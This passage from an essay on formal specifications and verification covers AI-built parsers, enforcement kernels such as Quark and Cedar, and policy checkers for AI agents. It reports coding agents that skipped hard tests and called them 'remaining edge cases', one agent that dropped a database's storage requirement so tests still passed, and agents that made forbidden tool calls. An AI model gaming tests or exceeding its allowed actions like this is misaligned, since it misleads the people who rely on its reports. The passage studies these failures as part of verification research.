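Wrapping an existing program is an alternative to writing it again. L4YAML, a parser for the configuration format YAML, has one core written in Lean, and its C, Python and Rust packages are thin adapters around that core. Programmers in all these languages use the same implementation, so n is still 1 and a specification 1.4 times as long isn't worthwhile. Stenström considered wrapping an existing Rust parser but didn't want users to have to install binary files. The break-even calculation should count only implementations that people have a reason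 to keep separate.

### HTML parsers and the html5lib tests

The AI agents that wrote JustHTML worked mainly by trying to pass the html5lib tests rather than by following the long HTML standard. These tests are a shared collection of thousands of pieces of HTML, each paired with the correct result.

*How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* (Stenström, 2025) recounts that the first version of JustHTML passed fewer than 1 percent of the tests. The agents ran the tests, changed the code and repeated this until every test passed. Stenström later had them start again from the logic of html5ever, a Rust parser. The result has about 3,000 lines. None of the other parsers Stenström tried passed 90 percent of the tests, and one of the most popular Python parsers passed 1 percent.

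Stenström then treated the tests as if they were a complete specification. The agents deleted any line of code that no test executed. One part of the parser shrank from 786 lines to 453 and became faster. Worried about having removed too much, Stenström had an agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates random inputs to provoke failures. The fuzzer broke the parser, but after repairs and new tests, the parser handled three million generated pages without crashing. This is good evidence that the parser doesn't crash, but it doesn't show that the parser builds the correct tree.

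The JavaScript version passed all the tests it ran and skipped 13 that involve scripts. Kyle Howells, who made the Swift version, had to stop an agent from skipping tests just because they were hard. *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift* says the agent passed 1,763 of the 1,770 tree-building tests, labeled the other seven "remaining edge cases" and went on to add features. Howells had a second agent delete the code that skipped those seven tests. The change that made them pass added only 34 lines to the tree-building code.

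With every test passing, Howells's own fuzzer still found a crash. When the Swift parser read this text as the contents of a drop-down list, it called itself without end:

```
<table></table><li><table></table>
```

Removing either table prevented the crash. Howells had already tried the inputs that crashed Stenström's parser, and none of them crashed the Swift version. The two programs agreed on the shared tests but had different faults elsewhere.

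A library also does more than the tests cover. OSV's *CVE-2026-5388* (2026), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, lists critical flaws in JustHTML versions before 1.15.0. Most were in features around the parser, such as those that remove dangerous content from pages. In some configurations, an attacker could get a script past this filtering.

### A library published without code

Drew Breunig's *All You Need is Specs?* (2026) introduced whenwords, a library of five functions that convert between times and phrases such as "3 hours ago". It consists of a specification of about 500 lines of English, a file of tests and a short prompt. Users give the prompt to a coding agent, which writes the library in their programming language and runs the tests until they pass. Breunig did this in seven languages and also produced a version in Excel formulas.

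By the break-even formula, seven implementations justify a specification up to seven times as long as one of them. But whenwords has no proofs, so a user who reads only the specification still relies on the tests to check everything the agent wrote. Breunig counted 125 tests at launch and later put the number at about 750. The SQLite database has 51,445 tests, and Breunig would not build on a version of it generated from a specification alone.

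The formula also leaves out the work of testing a change to the specification. Breunig points out that a line added to prevent a bug in the Elixir version might cause an agent to write a faulty Ruby or Python version. Testing four agents in 20 languages would take 80 builds. A proof for each version would catch any violation of the specification, but somebody would still have to produce 80 programs and their proofs.

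In *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, Breunig (2026) reports that users soon found tests whose expected results contradicted the specification's rounding rule, so an agent could pass them only by breaking the rule. Breunig concludes that writing the code helps people improve the specification. Larger projects, including a Python interpreter and a C compiler, relied on tests that other people had built up over years. In the compiler project, agents reduced the failures to about 1 percent, but then each repair broke something else.

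### Instruction sets and WebAssembly

Chip designers shared specifications among many products before AI wrote code. A processor's instruction set defines what each machine instruction does. In 2016, Alastair Reid, then at the chip designer Arm, described how the company had started to generate executable specifications from the same source as its manuals. Engineers ran Arm's processor tests on the specifications to find mistakes in them. They then checked processor designs against the specifications, using a model checker that explored a limited number of steps.

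An instruction's specification is close to a simulator for that instruction, so it would save little reading if only one simulator were needed. The specification is worth writing because manuals, processor designs, compilers and operating systems all depend on the same rules.

WebAssembly, a low-level language that browsers can run, also has a formal specification. Its editors used to write the rules by hand in both mathematical notation and English. Now they write each rule once in SpecTec, a specification language whose tools generate both forms. SpecTec can also generate an interpreter from the rules, so the editors can run WebAssembly's test suite against them. These tests check only the specification, so browser developers still have to test or verify their own implementations.

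### Why so many YAML parsers disagree

Most YAML implementations don't fully conform to the specification, as Gonzalez noted on Haskell for all. Yet YAML has everything that seems necessary for consistent implementations: a detailed specification, a public test suite and many users.

*Differential Testing of YAML Parsers*, a master's thesis at Paderborn University, compared 16 parsers in 10 programming languages on 1,000 generated documents. Where the results could be put in a common form, parsers interpreted 28.9 to 41.1 percent of the documents differently. The thesis used a majority vote among selected parsers as its standard, so a parser in the minority was not necessarily wrong. The generated documents may also be more unusual than those people write.

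Some of the disagreement arises because YAML is difficult to implement. In okuvshynov's *Validator Bench*, the best AI models wrote perfect checkers for TOML, a simpler configuration format, but YAML was considerably harder for them. Better models and more attempts can reduce this problem. *OCaml YAML library*, a forum thread, mentions a library that an AI agent wrote in one day in December 2025, and *Yamlrw Test Results* shows that it passes all 402 of its test cases.

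Another cause is that developers choose to follow an older version of YAML. PyYAML, the usual Python parser, has a pass rate of 76.3 percent according to *PyYAML-Pure*, the page of a competing package. *In Defense of YAML* (2026) attributes many complaints about the language to PyYAML's use of YAML 1.1 rules since 2006. Under those rules, the unquoted word `no` means false, so Norway's country code can be read as false. Under the usual rules of YAML 1.2, `no` is ordinary text. Switching PyYAML to the newer rules would break existing files that use `no` to turn a setting off, so AI that writes perfect parsers would not make the decision easier.

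### What a proof would add

A proof would help with mistakes in the code. If a formal specification allowed only one result for each document, all parsers proven to meet it would agree on every document, including untested ones. But somebody would first have to translate the YAML standard into a formal specification, and PyYAML's developers would have to want to meet it.

L4YAML is the most ambitious attempt. Rouquette, in *L4YAML*, reports about 63,700 lines of proof, while the two main files of the parser have 594 and 790 lines. The proofs have to cover two directions:

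```
soundness:      if the parser accepts a text, the text is valid YAML
                and the result has the right meaning
completeness:   if a text is valid YAML, the parser accepts it
```

A parser that rejects every document satisfies the first requirement, that every accepted text is valid. L4YAML's project description lists proof of the second requirement, for all texts in its formal version of YAML, as work in progress. The proofs for the first requirement are not quite finished either. According to one page of the manual, the proofs have no gaps, but according to another, there are seven. The manual also marks the theorem for the first requirement as depending on unfinished proofs.

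A finished proof can establish less than its name suggests. NASA JPL's *Mind the Fibration Gap*, a chapter of the manual, discusses a soundness theorem that would remain true if a change to the parser silently corrupted the contents of documents. The theorem requires only that the parser's stages fit together in some way, without specifying what they produce. A second theorem in the manual also requires the results to match valid YAML structures. A reviewer has to notice this difference in the specification, because if several parsers share the weaker theorem, all of them can be proved to satisfy it and still corrupt documents in different ways.

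### Errors in the shared specification

Suppose the shop's discount specification mistakenly uses `> 500` for the 10 percent rate. Ten programs that provably meet it would all charge too much for an order of exactly $500, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error. If ten programmers had each worked independently, using the shop's policy instead of the specification, they probably would not all have made this mistake.

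A shared English text preserves some of this protection because agents can interpret an unclear passage differently. OpenAI used differences among its versions of Symphony to find ambiguities. But AI-written programs may not all be independent of each other. JustHTML follows the logic of html5ever, and the JavaScript, OCaml and Swift versions all started from JustHTML. In a passage that Willison quotes in *AoAH Day 15* (2025), Anil Madhavapeddy, who made the OCaml version, acknowledged that most of its architectural logic came from JustHTML. If html5ever misreads a rule that the tests don't cover, all five parsers could have the same mistake.

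An error in a shared specification may be found sooner because more users encounter it. Suppose users report one in every 100 wrong results. An error will then produce about 100 wrong results before the first report, whether it is in one program or ten, but ten equally busy programs will reach that number in a tenth of the time. If each of the ten had its own error instead, users would get about 1,000 wrong results before they had reported all ten errors. Sharing a specification can therefore reduce the total harm from ordinary mistakes, as long as the specification doesn't contain many more errors than a typical program would.

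This reasoning fails for attackers, who don't report the errors they find and can use one error against every implementation. It also assumes that a correction reaches everyone. The specification's owners can fix it once, but each program then needs new code and a new proof. Breunig recommends libraries without code mainly for small utilities that people generate once and forget. He prefers ordinary shared code for software such as databases and web servers, whose users depend on regular security updates.

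## Verifying a small enforcement kernel instead of the whole application

Sharing a long specification spreads the work of reviewing it. Engineers can instead leave most of the program unspecified and send every sensitive action, such as opening a file or charging an account, through an enforcement kernel, a small component that blocks the actions a policy forbids. People review the policy and a proof shows that the kernel enforces it, so nobody has to trust the rest of the application.

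A small kernel that enforces a policy makes it much easier to prove that an application obeys that policy. Suppose a photo editor must never send pictures over the network. Without a kernel, a proof would have to cover all of the editor's code, perhaps a million lines. If the editor can reach the network only through a kernel, the proof has to cover only the kernel. The policy is an incomplete specification of the editor, however, so this approach doesn't make a complete specification any shorter.

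### Anderson's three conditions

The idea comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of these people might be malicious and able to run any program. The study proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the user may do. The monitor has to meet three conditions:

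1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. Every access goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

Anderson used these conditions to explain why existing systems were unsafe. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own part of memory. But programs needed the operating system, GCOS III, for tasks such as input and output. Most of GCOS III ran with the memory check turned off, which broke the second condition. Counting all of GCOS III as part of the monitor would have broken the third, because GCOS III and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

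AI-written proofs relax the third condition for the kernel's code, but the policy still has to be short enough for people to read.

### The Quark browser

In 2012, Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*, presented Quark, a web browser with a kernel verified in Coq. Each tab runs WebKit in a sandbox, which keeps it from using the network, disk, keyboard or screen directly. Loading a page works like this:

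1. The kernel starts a tab and gives it a web address.
2. The tab asks the kernel for the page, and the kernel fetches it.
3. WebKit works out what the page looks like and sends the kernel a picture.
4. If the user has selected that tab, the kernel passes the picture to a separate process that draws it on the screen.

Each tab belongs to one domain, such as google.com, for as long as it is open. It can connect directly to only that domain and its subdomains, such as mail.google.com. The same limit applies to cookies, the small records that websites store in a browser to keep a visitor logged in, for example. A tab can request a page from another domain through the kernel, but the kernel sends no cookies with the request, so the tab receives only what anyone could see without logging in.

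Jang and colleagues assumed that an attacker might fully control WebKit. They proved that even then, the kernel never connects a tab to another domain or gives it access to that domain's cookies. The kernel's response to one tab also doesn't depend on what other tabs do, and the address bar always shows the selected tab's domain.

| Part of Quark | Lines |
|---|---:|
| Kernel | 859 |
| Security properties | 142 |
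| Specification of basic operations, such as reading a message | 143 |
| Code for those operations (unverified) | 538 |
| Proofs | 4,383 |
| WebKit (unverified) | 969,109 |

WebKit is more than 1,100 times as long as the kernel, but the 142 lines of security properties are not a short specification of WebKit, because a browser that showed only blank pages would also satisfy them. The properties don't cover HTML, so a reviewer can ignore the long rules for parsing it.

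It is more informative to compare the properties with the kernel itself. An equivalent kernel in Python had 305 lines, about twice as many as the properties. The properties also depend on definitions, such as what counts as a subdomain, and on a more detailed specification that lists the correct response to each request. For a connection, it amounts to this:

```
tab t asks for a connection to host h:
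    h is within t's domain:   open the connection and give it to t
    otherwise:                reply with an error
```

The kernel's code has the same two branches, so at this level the specification and the program are nearly the same text, as with the discount rule. A reviewer interested only in connections and cookies can skip the detailed specification, because a proof links it to the short properties. The theorem that tabs don't affect one another refers directly to the detailed specification, so a reviewer has to read that specification too to know exactly what the theorem means.

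The guarantees also depend on the sandbox, the operating system and the 538 unverified lines. A tab that escaped the sandbox could bypass the kernel.

### Which policies a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyzed monitors that watch a program and stop it just before it violates a policy. Such a monitor knows only what the program has done so far in the current run. Three restrictions follow:

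- The policy must judge each run separately, because the monitor can't see what the program might have done in other runs.
- If a run is unacceptable so far, nothing that happens later may make it acceptable, because the program might stop at that point.
- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property. One example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which a monitor can enforce by remembering a single fact:

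```
at the start:             has_read := no
before reading a file:    has_read := yes
before sending:           require has_read = no
```

The kernel can also enforce the rule that no tab reads another site's cookies. A violation would be a single event, in which the kernel sends a tab another site's cookie, and the kernel can prevent it by first comparing the tab's domain with the cookie's.

"The page is displayed correctly" combines two requirements. The first is that the page eventually appears, which no monitor can ensure by stopping the browser. The second is that no wrong picture ever appears. This is a safety property, but to distinguish wrong pictures from right ones, the kernel would have to contain the rules for parsing and arranging every page, which make up much of WebKit.

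Schneider gives the example of a seller who must deliver a service after being paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else first, but the seller can still do nothing. A ten-second deadline would turn the requirement into a safety property, but a monitor still couldn't enforce it, because it can't stop time from passing.

Secrecy is difficult for a different reason. It depends on what could have happened in other runs, as with the cash machine's receipts. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending anything after reading a file, but this also blocks harmless messages. Quark's theorem about tabs does compare different runs, which is possible because the proof is based on the kernel's code and so covers everything the kernel could do.

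### Cedar

Quark has one policy for all its users, but most applications need their own rules about who may do what. Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services, lets developers write such rules separately from the application's code. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, use a to-do list application as an example. Three of its rules, in plain words, are:

```
permit   any action on a list   if the user owns the list
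permit   reading a list         if the user is one of its readers or editors
forbid   creating a list        if the user is an intern
```

Before a sensitive operation, the application sends a request to Cedar's authorization engine. The engine allows the request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

Cedar's formal model is 1,673 lines of Lean, and the Rust code that customers use is 15,693 lines, about nine times as long. Without its parser, which has no counterpart in the model, the Rust code is seven times as long as the model. The remaining Rust code includes optimizations and helpful error messages.

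The Lean model is also a working program. In tests, it typically took 6 microseconds to decide a request, compared with 10 for the Rust version. The model is therefore closer to a clean implementation than to a much shorter specification. The properties that Disselkoen and colleagues proved about it are shorter. One is that the engine denies a request whenever a "forbid" rule applies. They check that the Rust code matches the model by comparing the two on millions of random inputs, not by proof. This and other random testing had found 21 bugs by 2024, and work on the proofs had found four more.

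All applications that use Cedar share the engine, so each application's owners have to review only their own rules. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents verified tools that check, for example, whether one rule makes another redundant. In tests on eight example applications with 2 to 15 rules each, the tools found likely mistakes in three.

Cedar by itself doesn't meet Anderson's second condition. If a programmer forgets to send Cedar a request before some operation, Cedar can't deny the operation. Quark's tabs can't skip the check this way, because the sandbox leaves them no other way to reach the network.

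### Policies for AI agents

An enforcement kernel is especially useful for an AI agent, because nobody can write a complete specification of the language model that controls it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) puts a verified checker between customer-service agents and the tools they use to change orders or bookings. The checker lets an agent exchange an item, for example, only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed that exact exchange.

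Some of the rules depend on earlier events. For example, an agent must look up a flight's details before canceling it, so the checker keeps a history. Cedar evaluates each request without this history. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which uses Cedar for agents, leaves rules about required sequences of actions to future work.

The policies for retail, airline and telecom agents have 45 rules and 583 lines, or about 14 lines for each of the 43 tools. Agents made at least 33 forbidden state-changing calls without the checker and none with it. The share of tasks they completed fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent when the checker's refusals included explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

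In another set of tests, Sankar and colleagues used a stricter policy that let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on legitimate tasks dropped much more than under the earlier policy, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. The checker also doesn't cover what an agent tells a customer. In customer service and travel, attacks that did harm through the agent's reply still succeeded 30.2 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent without the checker.

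In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to agents that run commands on a computer. Their system runs each command in a sandbox, works out which files and connections it used, and keeps the changes only if a policy of about two dozen rules allows them. Some harmful actions break no rule about files, connections or privileges. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal guard can prevent these without making the agent less useful.

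### How policies grow

A simple policy often conflicts with what people want to do. Facebook loads much of its data from a second domain, fbcdn.net, and under Quark's basic rule a Facebook tab would have to reach that domain by a slower route. Jang and colleagues therefore hand-wrote lists of additional domains for the most popular sites. The link between fbcdn.net and Facebook doesn't follow from any general rule, so each such exception adds text to the policy.

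Other features don't work in Quark at all. A page can't include part of another site where the user is logged in, and tabs can't send each other messages. Supporting these features would require replacing "no tab affects another" in the policy with a description of how one tab may affect another.

The language for writing policies can grow too. Torlak reports that adding dates and durations to Cedar took 950 lines in its formal definition and proofs, and 26 days of work, partly because the English proposal was ambiguous. The verified analysis tools needed another 2,537 lines.

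Schneider recommends dividing a large policy into several simpler ones that must all hold. This makes the policy easier to understand and lets different components enforce different parts, but it doesn't remove any exceptions.

### Harm through permitted actions

A program can do harm without breaking the rules, as a leak in Quark shows. An attacker who has taken over a tab can put the site's cookies into a web address on the attacker's server and ask the kernel to fetch it. The kernel permits this because tabs may fetch public pages, and the request sends the cookies to the attacker.

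In a bank or tax office, most of the harm a program could do comes from permitted types of action carried out with the wrong details. A bank's kernel could require that customers pay only from their own accounts and confirm each amount and recipient. This short policy would have caught the transfer rule in Farchi's example that let one user debit another's account. But the bank also credits interest, which is a permitted type of action even when the amount is wrong. To catch that error, the kernel needs the interest rates, the formula and all the exceptions.

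The shipping company's 500 tariffs, each from 0 to 65,535 cents, show how the policy approaches the full specification. Suppose the kernel stores a band for each destination and blocks any tariff outside it. Narrower bands catch smaller errors but take more bits to identify:

| Bits per destination | Kernel's table | Largest error it permits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 bits | 65,535 cents |
| 4 | 2,000 bits | 4,095 cents |
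| 8 | 4,000 bits | 255 cents |
| 12 | 6,000 bits | 15 cents |
| 16 | 8,000 bits | 0 cents |

Each additional bit per destination halves the width of the bands and adds 500 bits to the table. A kernel that permits no errors contains the complete list of tariffs and could calculate the charges itself. Its policy is then as long as the specification of the calculation.

The company's reviewers could still skip the code for screens, storage and printing, as long as the kernel controlled the final charge. This could save them a lot of work if such code makes up most of the program. But the kernel couldn't make the rest of the program send out any bills.

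## What a long specification does to assurance by review

If required behavior can't be shortened, shared among programs or moved into a small kernel, people who want to rely on a proof have to review a long specification. The most ambitious plans for safe AI make this review harder, because they also require a description of the physical world.

### Proofs about the physical world

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that safety proofs are the only way to keep highly capable AI under control. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) described a general method with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that, within the model, the AI meets the specification or the risk of a violation stays below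 a set limit. One example is a machine that makes DNA, with a proof that the risk of harmful use is below such a limit.

A reviewer has to trust the world model as well as the safety specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can write such a model for the most serious threats. To predict exactly how an unfamiliar virus would affect people, a model would have to simulate the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Dickson adds that nobody could measure a body's starting state in enough detail, and that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

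Existing proofs about machines cover much less. Engineers used a verification tool on the software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but proved nothing about the landing. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

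One reply calls Dickson's critique a straw man because the proposals include narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The rule for that machine could be short, such as refusing any order that contains a listed sequence. But reviewers would have to check the list, which might be long, and the rule wouldn't cover a dangerous virus that nobody had listed.

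In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. The aim is to protect infrastructure, for example with hardware that provably doesn't leak its cryptographic keys. Another reader asked how anyone could specify that a program does no harm elsewhere. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown fault in an old database server on the Internet. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might contact, including its faults.

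They also disagreed about physics. Dickson had written that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete formal rules. Omohundro answered that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience. A third participant objected that engineers can't calculate most large-scale behavior from the fundamental laws, so they use different approximations for each application and fit them to measurements. The laws may be short, but a usable world model would have to include these approximations.

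### Current proposals

Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted it would help much with models and specifications. AI now writes the proofs, and many current proposals, including Kleppmann's, apply them to ordinary software. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate verification, security may no longer depend on a race to patch each new flaw.

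Tegmark goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, where he wants to outlaw artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at any task, unless it comes with at least a numerical limit on its risks. As a small demonstration, he describes a tool that analyzes a network trained to add numbers and writes Python code that does the same. The researchers then prove the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition has a short specification, though, and nobody has one for recognizing pedestrians. Another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software written by AI but denies it can replace other work on AI safety.

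### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

The largest results so far come from Anthropic and the research company Theorem, which announced proofs about 123 open-source libraries in October 2026. They started from existing fuzz tests, each of which feeds random data to one part of a library and watches for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests. In plain words, each one establishes this:

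```
for every input shorter than 64 MB:
    the program exits normally, with no crash,
    memory error or failed assertion
```

The requirement is short and almost the same for every library. Its exact meaning depends on the code of the fuzz test and on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, which a reviewer also has to trust. The model assumes a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. But many proofs can share one model, so people need to review it only once.

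The proofs are far longer. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Because the proofs are about the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

These proofs don't show that the software does everything it is required to do. Unless the fuzz test checks the results, a library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy the requirement.

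Two other results from the project come closer. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. It also wrote a Rust interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Both interpreters then ran more than 1.7 million random programs. According to OpenNET, they gave the same result for 99.95 percent of them, which leaves roughly 850 that differed, all because of known edge cases.

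Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, are working on CPython itself. They have Claude Opus 5.5 copy its functions line by line from C into Lean. The copies and the proofs about them already have 613,318 lines but cover only 16 percent of the program. One function calculates how many numbers a range contains:

```
step > 0 and lo < hi:   1 + (hi - 1 - lo) / step
step < 0 and lo > hi:   1 + (lo - 1 - hi) / (-step)
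otherwise:              0
```

For a range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, the calculation gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, which counts the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy has the same three cases as the C code, so reading it instead would not save a reviewer any work.

### Thirty hours of reading

Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. The roughly 6,000 lines of SibylFS, the file system model, would take 30 hours. The 8,600 lines of logic in the TCP specification would take 43 hours, and the 92,000 lines of French income tax rules would take 460 hours, or almost three months of full-time work.

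A reviewer may need to read more slowly. *The Specification Spectrum* suggests that a line of specification takes more thought to write than a line of code. If the same is true of reading and a reviewer manages only 50 lines an hour, reading SibylFS takes 120 hours. That is still a small fraction of the 11 person-years spent verifying seL4, so the owners of widely used software could have its specification read several times.

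The more serious problem is that reviewers miss errors. In the AuXSpec study of small programming problems, attempts to prove the specifications exposed five faults, and human reviewers had caught three of them. This suggests a detection rate of about 60 percent, though the sample is tiny and the specifications were short. Suppose a 6,000-line specification contains 30 errors, one for every 200 lines, and each reading finds 60 percent of those that remain. After *k* readings, the number left is

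```
30 * 0.4^k
```

This formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each reading finds 85 percent of the 20 easier errors but only 10 percent of the 10 harder ones. The first reading again leaves 12 errors, but later readings help much less:

| Readings | Hours | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if 10 are harder |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30 | 12 | 12 |
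| 2 | 60 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 90 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 120 | 1 | 7 |

Missing rules are probably among the harder errors to catch, because the reviewer has no faulty line to notice. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. The database passed its tests. If a specification left out that requirement by accident, a reviewer could easily overlook its absence among 6,000 lines.

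The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay equally attentive for 30 hours, but people tire of long texts in any language. They may also approve a text they haven't fully understood, as most of the French law students who certified the faulty Catala text did.

### Checking a specification without reading all of it

A long specification can still be worth having because reading is only one way to check it. If a computer can run the specification, developers can compare it with real systems. The SibylFS tests run quickly enough to repeat after every change. Andrews and Zhang test each copied function on tens of thousands of inputs before attempting proofs about it.

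Tests can miss rare differences. If a specification is wrong for one input in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the error is

```
(1 - 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.90
```

*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* uses this calculation to show the limits of testing programs, and the calculation applies equally to specifications. With 10,000 tests, the chance of missing the error is still 37 percent.

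Proving facts about a specification can expose errors that comparing its outputs with the original program's can't. An exact copy of CPython has the same faults as the original, so their outputs agree even where both are wrong. While trying to prove statements about the copies, the agents found enough problems for 418 bug reports. About 55 of these bugs allow ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory.

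Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that developers can use a formal model for fuzzing, regression tests and code generation even before they have verified a program.

Long specifications are easier to maintain than to review for the first time. If 10 percent of a 6,000-line specification changes in a year, reading the changed lines takes three hours. Some code changes, such as adding fast commits to ext4, need no review of the specification.

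Reviewers who read only the changed lines can miss some effects of a change. In SibylFS, for example, a change to path resolution can affect nearly every call, even though the text for those calls stays the same. Developers therefore need to rerun the tests and recheck the proofs after each change.

Reviewers also need to know which lines to review. *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026) describes projects that keep theorem statements in a separate directory from the proofs. Tools check that each proof establishes exactly the statement in that directory, and experts can sign off on the statements. An AI agent therefore can't quietly weaken a requirement to make its proof succeed.

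### When people don't know what they want

Reviewers can't recognize an error if they don't know what the program should do. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes typical conversations with clients. One client offers two slides as the specification of a huge system, and another offers 7,000 pages. When Galois finds that the system contradicts the document, the client may reply that the difference doesn't matter or that the system changed six months ago. When asked whether the system should permit some rare behavior, clients often say they have never thought about it.

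A specification could permit every behavior about which the client has no opinion. This is safe only if the client still doesn't mind when the behavior occurs. Clients may form an opinion only after seeing the harm, and in that case the specification was incomplete from the start.

The uncertainty can persist even when a format has a well-maintained standard and many implementations, as PDF does. Users blame their PDF reader if a document doesn't open, so developers make readers repair faulty documents, and each reader does this slightly differently. Galois could not classify most of the PDFs in a large collection as clearly good or clearly bad. After Galois had worked with the PDF Association for several years, its formal specification still matched neither how real readers behave nor any agreed account of how they should behave.

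Galois concludes that for most systems, no precise and coherent specification can be written with today's methods. The history of HTML suggests that the obstacle is partly a lack of agreement, because browser developers eventually adopted a single method for repairing faulty pages. A similar agreement on PDF would have to include the developers of many more programs, and the resulting specification would probably be long.

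Galois considers compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and small operating system kernels the natural candidates for verification, because people largely agree on what these systems should do. Parsers qualify only when people agree on the format, as YAML shows. Galois expects AI to make proofs for such systems easy to produce, after which progress will stall because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

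AI can help people discover what they want, though. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways of using language models to find code that violates implicit rules about how software should work. The simplest methods worked best. Such a violation may reveal a rule that belongs in the specification, but the people responsible still have to decide whether they want that rule.

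### Guarantees that survive

Reviewers can protect the most important requirements from errors elsewhere in a long specification. Let S be the long specification and P a short requirement, such as the SibylFS rule that a call that returns an error leaves the files unchanged. Then:

```
if  the program refines S
and S implies P
then the program satisfies P
```

If a proof checker confirms both steps, the program can't violate P, even if S has wrong error codes or omits rules. The reviewer has to understand P and the definitions it uses, but can skip the rest of S. This works for requirements about individual runs. A proof of secrecy needs a stricter form of refinement, such as Morgan's.

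Such short requirements exist for most of the systems whose full behavior takes a long text to describe:

| System | Guarantee with a short statement | What people must establish in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Library that reads files | No input causes a crash or memory error | The results are right |
| File system | A failed call changes no files | Paths and error codes follow the rules |
| Network protocol | An attacker never learns the key, given a model of the protocol | The program works with other people's software |
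| Tax program | People who differ only in name owe the same tax | The amounts are right |
| Car with cameras | The car avoids collisions while perception errors stay within set limits | Errors stay within those limits on real roads |
| AI agent with tools | The agent makes no forbidden calls | Its permitted calls and its replies do no harm |

These guarantees are not equally useful. Proving that a library has no memory errors rules out a common kind of attack, even if some of the library's results are wrong. But a tax program can treat everyone equally and fail at its main task because it uses the wrong rates, so its owners still have to check the rates.
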